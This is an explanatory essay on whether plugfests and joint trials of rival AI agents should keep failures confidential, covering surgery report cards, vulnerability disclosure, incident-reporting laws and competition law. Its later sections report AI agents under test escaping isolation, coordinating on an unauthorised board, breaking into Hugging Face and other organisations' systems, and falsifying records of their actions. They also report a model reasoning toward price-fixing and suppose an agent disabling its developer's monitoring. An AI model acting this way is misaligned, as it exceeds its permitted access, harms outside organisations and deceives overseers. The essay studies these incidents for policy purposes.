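ETSI's slide deck *Achieving Interoperability* lists the consequences of interoperability failures as front-page headlines, a falling share price and permanent damage to the brand. These are failures in the field, where customers already depend on the product. A prototype's failure in a laboratory should do much less harm. Fear of failing in the field is also a reason to attend a plugfest, since the vendor may find the fault there first.

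Better evidence comes from medicine, where Pennsylvania has published "report cards" on heart bypass surgery since 1992. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* that surgeons with poor ratings then performed fewer operations, as did unrated surgeons. They found no effect on more highly rated surgeons, or on hospitals of any rating. People can therefore lose business when results are published, but here individual surgeons lost it, and a vendor is more like a hospital.

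Some vendors hide their failures when they can. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory that tests security software, let vendors that missed its certification remain anonymous in its *Endpoint Prevention Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), which uses the label "Vendor A". But these vendors had already entered the test, so their choice shows that they disliked publicity, not that they would have stayed away if anonymity had not been offered.

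An NDA may also do little to remove the fear. In 1996 the Printer Working Group, an industry body, discussed whether to admit observers to an interoperability test it was preparing. In *Non-participants allowed at Interoperability Testing*, Pentecost (1996), an engineer at HP, wrote that anyone could find the misbehaving printer by obtaining the printers and testing them. He thought secrecy could work only if the organisers also hid the list of participants, and he wasn't sure whom an NDA would protect. His point applies to products that outsiders can buy, so an NDA lowers *q* much more for a prototype.

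### Attendance with and without names

In the mid-2000s, SIPit events and a trade magazine, *Network World*, both tested products that used the same telephone standard, the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). SIPit kept individual results confidential. According to JPNIC, which runs Japan's internet registry, it was held twice a year and usually drew around a hundred companies. *Network World* published the failures from its own test. In *Advanced SIP interoperability is slow in the making*, Snyder (2005) reported that 18% of 1,113 tests failed. He named a Grandstream device that locked up and a series of 3Com phones that performed so badly that 3Com's engineers withdrew them.

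The magazine's test had 25 vendors. SIP Forum's *Activity report* records 73 companies at the SIPit of October 2006, which seems to support the organisers. But the Forum's *SIPit 21 Results* records only 38 in Beijing a year later, under the same custom of secrecy. Those 38 brought about 70 implementations, slightly fewer than the 75 products in the magazine's test. The location and the state of the technology may affect attendance as much as confidentiality does. The events also had different purposes, since SIPit was for developers and the magazine was advising buyers.

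MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, tests security products by imitating the methods of known hacker groups to see whether the products detect them. It publishes the results under the vendors' names but doesn't rank them. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) reports 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The results were public throughout, so naming vendors can't alone explain the fall.

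Part of the fall fits the decision rule. In 2024 about two-thirds of the participants had a detection rate below 50%. Techzine reports that a year later the weaker ones had gone and the average detection rate was almost 100%. Vendors that had learned they were likely to fail probably saw no reason to do so again in public.

But strong vendors also left. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew in 2025, all saying that they wanted to concentrate on their products. Palo Alto Networks (2025) pointed out that its product had detected every technique in the previous two rounds. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, added that the test took a lot of staff time, that MITRE may have made it too hard that year, and that a forum in which vendors helped to set its aims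 had lapsed. Most of these reasons raise *C* in the decision rule.

Palo Alto Networks has since entered another public test, so it evidently wasn't avoiding publicity as such. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists it with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos among the participants in PIVOT, which is run by the British laboratory SE Labs. SE Labs will publish rankings of the products in early 2027, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026).

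AV-Comparatives doesn't name vendors that fall short. It tested 14 products in its main 2026 test, and its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) names only the 11 that earned certification. Fourteen is hardly more than MITRE's 11, so anonymity for failures didn't attract many vendors.

The 5G Challenge, the US government contest for mobile-network equipment, shows that vendors will risk publicity if the benefit is large enough. In 2023 the rules allowed NTIA to name vendors that failed the later stages. Pinson, Poletti and colleagues (2025), in *Test Plans, Results, and Lessons Learned About Open RAN Integration*, count 37 product applications that year, up from 11 in 2022. Entrants could also win prizes and use the laboratory for free, and the market was maturing, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of naming.

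| Event | Treatment of failures | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| *Network World* SIP test, 2005 | Named | 25 vendors, 75 products |
| SIPit, October 2006 | Confidential | 73 companies, 90 implementations |
| SIPit, November 2007 | Confidential | 38 companies, about 70 implementations |
| MITRE, 2022 | Public results by vendor | 30 vendors |
| MITRE, 2025 | Public results by vendor | 11 vendors |
| 5G Challenge, 2023 | Naming allowed in later stages | 37 product applications |
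| AV-Comparatives, 2026 | Unnamed | 14 products |

In each of these comparisons, more than the naming rule differs. The figures also leave out vendors that considered coming and decided against it, and their reasons would be the best evidence. An organiser could collect some of those reasons by asking companies that decline an invitation whether public results, or the lack of them, influenced the decision.

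### What vendors bring and what they fix

Vendors bring unfinished products to confidential events. JPNIC's *Information for new SIPIT attendees* says that companies tended to bring both production and cutting-edge versions. At that time SIPit had no formal NDA, only a shared understanding that the details would stay private. Such an understanding may therefore be enough where the same engineers meet twice a year and want to be welcome at the next event.

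Confidential events also attract companies with little to hide. Ethernet Alliance (2019) named thirteen participants in its April 2019 plugfest, and about half of them make test and measurement equipment. The event's pass rate was high, probably because most of the products were fairly mature or their makers fixed them during the week.

A vendor that fears a public failure can still take part by choosing tests it expects to pass. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which writes specifications for mobile networks built from several vendors' parts, runs PlugFests that end with a presentation of results. Pinson and colleagues explain that the partners spend several months getting their products to work together, choosing test cases and rehearsing. At the 5G Challenge, the host laboratory removed most of this choice by using a common set of tests and pairing vendors that mostly had not worked together before.

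There is good evidence that engineers fix faults at plugfests. At the October 2006 SIPit, fifteen implementations supported some version of GRUU, a way to address a particular device when a user has several. The SIP Forum reports that none of them worked together until developers changed their code at the event. By the end, a few teams had some scenarios working.

But engineers fix faults at public tests too. Snyder reports that a program called SIP Express Router had serious problems completing calls in the *Network World* test until the testers installed an unreleased version. Neither example shows whether the repairs reached customers. Confidentiality probably helps most with faults that a vendor would never have brought to a public test.

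### Openness inside the laboratory

Pinson and colleagues found that contestants in the 5G Challenges made significantly faster progress once they stopped blaming each other's systems and worked together. The contestants spent much of their time comparing log files and settings. The specifications offer hundreds of parameters, so a vendor that hid its settings would have made a mismatch much harder to find.

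The organisers observed this but give no times for cooperative and uncooperative teams. Early progress may also have made teams more cooperative, because engineers find it easier to be friendly when their products are starting to work. NTIA also changed the procedure between the two contests. In 2023 the host laboratory helped vendors coordinate before they connected their products, and NTIA credits this with raising successful integrations from one to four.

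The finding concerns openness between vendors, which can coexist with secrecy towards the public. ETSI's claim that an NDA ensures cooperation relies on this combination. An engineer can show a rival her log files because the NDA forbids the rival to pass them on. The 5G Challenge suggests that the threat of publicity doesn't prevent such openness, at least when a pair has to succeed together to win a prize.

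Pinson and colleagues also list lack of trust as an obstacle to cooperation, and say that independent arbitration by a test laboratory makes disagreements easier to resolve. A neutral host may therefore provide some of the trust that organisers expect from an NDA.

Six teams tried to connect their products in 2023 and four passed the mandatory tests, but the report doesn't name the two that did not pass.

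### Surgeons and pilots

The best-known study of how named results change behaviour is about heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. A drop in deaths after surgery would not by itself show that care had improved, because surgeons could also lower their death rates by refusing the sickest patients.

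Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by also following elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had the operation. Report cards hardly affect who has a heart attack, although they can change who has surgery. The researchers used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

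They found that surgeons performed more bypass operations after the report cards appeared, but shifted them towards healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. One benefit, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

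A vendor that picks easy tests and familiar partners, like a surgeon who picks healthy patients, improves its published results by avoiding difficult cases. The comparison is weaker on attendance, because the report cards were compulsory and surgeons could avoid them only by turning patients away. Products also differ less than patients do, so an organiser can set everyone the same tests, as the 5G Challenge did. The study therefore supports the claim that naming participants changes what they attempt, but offers little evidence on whether it deters vendors from attending.

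In US aviation, for example, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, began the programme in 1975. NASA took over handling the reports the next year, because people were expected to speak more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. It has received well over a million reports.

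Like an anonymous plugfest report, an ASRS report lets others learn from a failure without knowing whose it was. But a pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake, so the information would be lost without the report, whereas at a plugfest the other vendor sees the failure too. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, an incentive vendors don't have, so the number of ASRS reports doesn't measure the effect of confidentiality alone. The history of ASRS does support the use of a neutral host, since the FAA gave up receiving the reports itself to gain pilots' trust.

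### Weaker pressure to fix defects

Keeping results secret may slow repairs, an objection that database users already raise against DeWitt clauses. Research on report cards for surgeons offers some support. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviews that research and concludes that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them, but that this is also the only time they lead surgeons to select healthier patients.

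One reply is that customers can discover interoperability faults by using a product, while patients have no similar way to discover a surgeon's death rate. If a telephone system drops calls, its users notice, and the vendor has to pay for support or loses the next order. Publicity also can't remove every obstacle to a repair. Pinson and colleagues write that the problems in the 5G Challenges included a lack of money to fix software and contracts that provided too little support for other companies' modules.

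This reply works for functions that people use every day, but it is much weaker for an emergency alert that a user may need once in ten years, because a fault may go unnoticed until then.

### A poor total harms everyone

The other objection is that an unnamed failure damages the participants whose products worked. *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem*, a 2002 paper by Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett, describes the general problem. If outsiders can't tell good companies from bad ones, the companies share a reputation that any of them can damage. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, trust in the whole chemical industry suffered, including companies that had nothing to do with the plant.

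An aggregate report can have the same effect on a small scale. Suppose ten vendors each contribute an equal share of an event's results, and nine pass 98% of their tests while the other passes 28%. The published pass rate is 91%. Buyers who know only this figure will expect 91% from each vendor, so the nine stronger vendors look 7 percentage points worse than they are and the weakest looks 63 points better.

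This harm probably keeps few vendors away, because a poor total makes buyers doubt the technology, including the products of absent vendors. The exception is an event that publishes its list of participants, since buyers may suspect those companies first. The shared harm also gives strong vendors a reason to help weak ones fix their faults during the week.

Strong vendors would still prefer buyers to know which products passed. According to King, Lenox and Barnett, one way a company can escape a shared reputation is to help outsiders tell it apart from the rest. An organiser can allow this without naming any failures by letting vendors announce the tests they passed, but VESA and Bluetooth SIG prevent it by banning the promotional use of results.

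## Findings that may not be kept confidential

Suppose engineers at a plugfest discover three things in one day. Two telephone systems can't transfer calls to each other. One of the systems, which hospitals already use, lets a stranger listen in on calls. A wrong setting has sent two hundred test alarms to a real ambulance service. A broad NDA would cover all three, but the reasons for keeping them secret are not equally good.

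The incompatibility mainly costs money, and a hospital can test the two systems together before paying to combine them. Hospitals that already use the insecure system can't protect their calls from a flaw they don't know about. But an immediate announcement would also alert attackers before the hospitals had a repair, so a short period of secrecy protects the users too. The ambulance service never agreed to the test and needs to know at once that the alarms were false, since secrecy would protect only the people who sent them.

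### Security flaws in products already in use

Security researchers have a standard procedure for such flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the product's maker privately and gives it time to confirm the flaw and release a fix. Then one or both of them publish a description. If several makers' products have the same flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all and arrange a common publication date.

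The finder also sets a deadline, because a maker that could postpone publication forever would have little reason to fix the flaw quickly. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after its first report to the maker, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

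In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, found a flaw in WPA2, the standard that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. In mid-July he wrote to the makers of the products he had tested. A coordinator alerted many more makers at the end of August, and the public learned of the flaw on 16 October. A plugfest organiser can publish some defects in a standard straight away, such as a missing field in a message definition, with little harm. Publishing a security flaw that quickly isn't safe, because it may affect every product that follows the standard correctly.

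Under a plugfest NDA, an engineer can tell a competitor about a flaw in the competitor's product. But if the competitor does nothing, she can't publish the flaw or report it to a vulnerability coordinator. She also can't warn the maker of a faulty component if that maker wasn't at the event. Plugfest NDAs commonly last between one and five years, far longer than the usual disclosure deadlines of 45 or 90 days.

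An organiser could write an exception to the confidentiality rules for flaws in products already on sale. It would let the finder inform the maker and a coordinator immediately, and publish after 90 days. Prototypes wouldn't need the exception unless they shared code with a product customers already had.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also requires makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. This duty started on 11 September 2026, according to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). The duty doesn't cover a flaw that only the engineers at a plugfest have found.

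### Agents under test that entered outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, dates the activity there to 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI noticed something suspicious three days later, on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

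In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had told another company about a previously unknown flaw in that company's software. It didn't name the product until a week later. It also reported that its agents had used four accounts on four other services. It didn't name these services, but promised to keep notifying the owners of such services directly. Anonymity in a plugfest report protects the vendor whose product failed, but OpenAI identified itself and withheld the names of some of those affected.

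OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, a competing developer, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and by the next day had identified three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July. By 30 July, when it published its account, it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

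In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It disclosed the case in September and reported that it had notified everyone affected and had found no other case as severe in a much larger set of about 481 million records.

| Incident | Date | Developer found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
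| Three incidents with Anthropic's models | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth incident with an Anthropic model | January | August | September |

Most of the delay at Anthropic came before anyone had found the incidents. Anthropic started telling the organisations its models had entered three days after it learned of the first three incidents, and it told the public after six days. But it had looked for incidents only because OpenAI, a competitor, had published. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, those organisations might have learned of the incidents much later or not at all. A confidentiality rule that covers harm to outsiders would therefore suppress the warnings that lead other developers to check.

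Quick disclosure may also include judgements that later have to be withdrawn. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it withdrew that judgement because it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims. But the affected organisations needed the facts about the intrusions in July, and could wait for an explanation of the models' behaviour.

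### Independent review under a developer's conditions

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

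OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. For example, it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, though METR's private report had more than a hundred. In return, METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. A reader can't check this, but learns more than from a report that doesn't disclose its omissions. The organiser of a joint trial could publish a similar statement about the failures it left out.

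METR acknowledges in a footnote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Plugfest organisers cite the same concern about discouraging participation as a reason to hide vendors' names. METR's footnote shows that this concern can influence a report even when the developer's name and the incident are already public.

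Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August from its own testing of a Claude model. The NDA for a joint trial should likewise let the host disclose an incident itself, because the host may notice it first and the developer may prefer to wait.

METR also wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. The proposal would be voluntary, unlike the laws below, which are binding on developers for the incidents they cover.

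### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include many that help select job applicants or form part of medical devices. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

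The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. If the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

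The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the law. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the general start date is still 2 August 2026, with no exception for Article 73. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 73 has therefore applied since August, but it probably has little practical effect until some systems legally count as high-risk.

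Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025.

The Act excludes research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A joint trial of unreleased agents in a simulated shop would therefore fall outside it. If an agent reached a real shop by mistake, lawyers could argue about whether the test had become a real-world one, but the incident would still have to involve serious harm to be reportable. The exclusion doesn't cover agents already on sale, but a failed purchase in a simulation harms nobody and so isn't a serious incident.

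A provider may have to take account of a failure found in a joint trial, even if the results are confidential. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider's monitoring of a high-risk system on the market must include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems, and a joint trial produces evidence of those interactions. Authorities can demand documents from the provider, and an NDA with a competitor wouldn't override that power.

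### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls California's SB 53 the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

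The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, either after someone steals or tampers with a model or after the developer loses control of it. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

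That last kind is the most likely to cover a failure seen only in a joint trial. If a buying agent switched off its developer's monitoring to close a deal faster, the developer might have to report it, because the trial was testing shopping rather than deception. If the agent instead lied to the seller's agent about its budget, the law wouldn't apply, because the agent would have deceived another company's product and not its own developer.

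The Hugging Face incident shows how high these thresholds are. No account of it mentions an injury or damage near $1 billion. But METR found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which might count as deceiving the developer. Lawyers would have to judge whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

From 2027, SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the incidents in anonymised and aggregated form. California has so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which one a summary describes.

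New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows the Californian law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Start | What a developer or maker must report | Would it reach a failure seen only in a joint trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | No, unless the trial causes such harm |
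| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | No, unless the trial causes such harm and the testing exclusion doesn't apply |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Injuries, catastrophes and some deception of the developer | Possibly, if an agent deceives its own developer |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar incidents to SB 53 | Possibly, on similar grounds |
| Cyber Resilience Act | September 2026 for reporting | Flaws that attackers are exploiting | No |

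An ordinary failure between two agents can therefore stay confidential under all five laws. So can some harm to outsiders, such as a break-in that injures nobody and causes modest losses. Any reports these laws require go to authorities, and such harm may not have to be reported at all, so the organiser of a joint trial would have to write a duty to notify victims into its own rules.

### California's suit against OpenAI

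An incident that falls outside the reporting laws can still lead to a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit mainly accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. These laws are not specific to AI. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the alleged practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

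The suit also alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents (Anews, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

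OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The court has not yet ruled, but developers considering a joint trial can already see that publishing an account of the worst incident doesn't satisfy an investigator who wants to know about the other incidents too.

Other states have made demands too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Plugfest NDAs often make an exception for legal orders, and a court could enforce a subpoena even without that exception. An investigator who obtained the logs of a joint trial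 would have evidence about every developer that took part. Keeping no record of individual failures, as at Wi-Fi Alliance events, would limit that evidence but make it harder to trace an intrusion and warn the victim.

### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and it may not punish them for doing so. A software engineer who only connects the agents at a joint trial might not qualify, and the protection covers dangers from the employer's own activities, not from a competitor's.

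EU law is broader on this point. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report a breach at their own organisation or at another one they deal with through their work, so it could cover an engineer who saw a competitor's agent misbehave. Private agreements can't remove these rights. However, the engineer must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone broke the law, and an embarrassing failure usually doesn't break the law.

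American federal law also gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would specifically protect AI workers. An organiser could avoid some uncertainty by stating in the NDA that anyone may report a suspected danger or violation to an authority.

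### What competitors may tell each other

Competition law can restrict what participants tell each other, even when keeping information from the public causes no problem. If two sellers tell each other next month's prices, each can raise its own with less fear that the other will undercut it. This can harm customers even if the sellers never agree on a price.

Under its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, the European Commission considers whether the information in such exchanges is commercially sensitive, how old and detailed it is, whether it is public, and how many companies compete in the market. Sharing future prices and plans carries the most risk. Properly aggregated figures rarely cause concern, but aggregation protects less when the market has only a few companies. The guidelines suggest passing sensitive data through an independent third party or a "clean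 team" of employees who have no part in commercial decisions.

Whether a purchase between two agents succeeded is mostly technical information, but a trial could also reveal how large a discount a selling agent will accept, or what an unreleased model can do. The organiser can reduce the risk by using invented goods and prices, and by keeping release dates out of the discussion. It should also watch the agents' behaviour, because Anthropic says one of its models, Claude Fable 5, had convinced itself to fix prices in a business simulation.

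In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers had met to discuss technology, and the Commission did not object to some of the results, such as a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a common message format, but an agreement not to make their agents safer than a certain level would be very risky.

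### Why four developers could not meet the five-contributor test

American companies used to have a numerical rule of thumb, which came from a 1996 policy statement on health care by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. Barring exceptional circumstances, the agencies would not challenge hospitals for taking part in surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey and the shared data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five hospitals, with none contributing more than 25%, and no hospital's data could be identifiable. Companies in other industries adopted the same test.

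Four AI developers would fall short of the minimum of five. They would probably also fail the 25% limit on each developer's share. Four shares average 25%, so unless they are all equal, at least one must be larger.

A fifth developer wouldn't solve the problem for detailed results, because the test applied to each figure separately. The success rate of one pair of agents has only two contributors. If three of the five developers brought selling agents, a figure for selling agents alone would have three. The group could share little more than the event's overall total. Statistics offices often accept three contributors, so a figure could meet their standards for anonymity and still fail this test.

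The three-month delay would be just as awkward. Developers come to a trial to fix their agents, and they might have replaced the models before they were allowed to exchange the results.

The test only defined a safety zone, so failing it never made an exchange illegal, and the original statement covered prices and wages, not technical faults. The Department of Justice withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. The Department considered it out of date, partly because modern software can extract more from aggregated or old data. In September 2023 the Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collects detailed figures from meat producers and sends them reports. In earlier cases over chicken prices, buyers had alleged that producers could identify one another's anonymous figures. With the policy withdrawn, developers can no longer rely on the number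 of contributors for legal protection, even if they find a fifth.

### Newer rules on cooperation

In December 2024, the two American agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In early 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new guidance. Until they replace the guidelines, developers have to rely on court decisions and the statutes.

An older statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, could help. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture, including one that tests prototypes, against its harm to competition. Partners that notify the agencies within 90 days of their written agreement face claims only for actual damages, not the usual triple damages. The agencies then publish the partners' names, so this protection isn't available to a trial with a secret list of participants. The Act also doesn't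 cover exchanges of prices or marketing plans that the research doesn't need.

Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". An agreement between competitors to slow development would carry much more legal risk than a joint trial, because it could limit what customers can buy. Developers that want to discuss both should keep the discussions separate, so that a meeting about why two agents failed to complete a purchase doesn't turn into one about when to release the next model.

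## How joint tests of rival AI systems have been reported

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and governments and industry groups have tested models from several developers at once. In nearly all of these tests, each model worked alone on the same tasks. In a joint trial, agents from different developers would interact with each other.

In a side-by-side test, each failure can be attributed to one model, and the evaluator may be the only one who sees it. These tests therefore avoid the disputes over fault that arise at plugfests, but they still show when evaluators name AI developers and what reasons they give for withholding names.

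### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each company published its findings on 27 August and named every model it tested. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the other's developer API, and each relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could complete the tests.

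In the largest part of Anthropic's work, an agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the OpenAI models, inventing the users and the situations. The Claude agent acted as an examiner with no customer of its own to serve, and Anthropic wasn't testing how well the two worked together.

Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, including its own. Anthropic hid the models' identities from the scorer, except in rare cases where a model named itself. This reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't remove it, because a model might still give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

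Each report describes failures that a plugfest organiser would have kept anonymous. In one of Anthropic's simulations, GPT-4.1 recommended leveraged funds and cryptocurrency for a 68-year-old widow who was worried about volatility, in a plan that would have roughly tripled the fees she paid. OpenAI gave Claude Opus 4 a password to protect, and the model revealed it after correctly reasoning that the user was trying to trick it. Anthropic also found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, and OpenAI found the Claude models slightly better than o3 at resisting users who tried to override their instructions.

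The two companies exchanged results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say this was to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about how each had used the other's models. Each company then published its own report, so they didn't have to agree on a common text. The exchange gave each a chance to correct mistakes, but each also knew the other was about to report publicly on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

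The two companies probably found it easier to be named than vendors would at a plugfest. Their models were already on sale, so anybody could test them, and both companies ran the same risk. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-5, and could point to improvements in several of the areas Anthropic had criticised, which a vendor with only an unfinished prototype could not do.

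### The government institutes' joint exercises

Ten governments and public bodies belong to the network of AI institutes that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint testing exercises. The network revealed less about the models with each exercise.

The first exercise, in November 2024, tested only one model, so there was no rival to compare it with. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, identified the model in its slides as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

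In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names the two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, but calls them "Model A" and "Model B" in the results. More than 80% of Model A's responses were acceptable, compared with more than 60% of Model B's.

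A reader who guesses which of the two letters stands for which model has a 50% chance of being right. A reader can do better by repeating the tests, because anyone can download both models and the institutes published the test questions. The labels therefore keep a casual reader from ranking the two companies, but a competitor could work out which is which in a few days.

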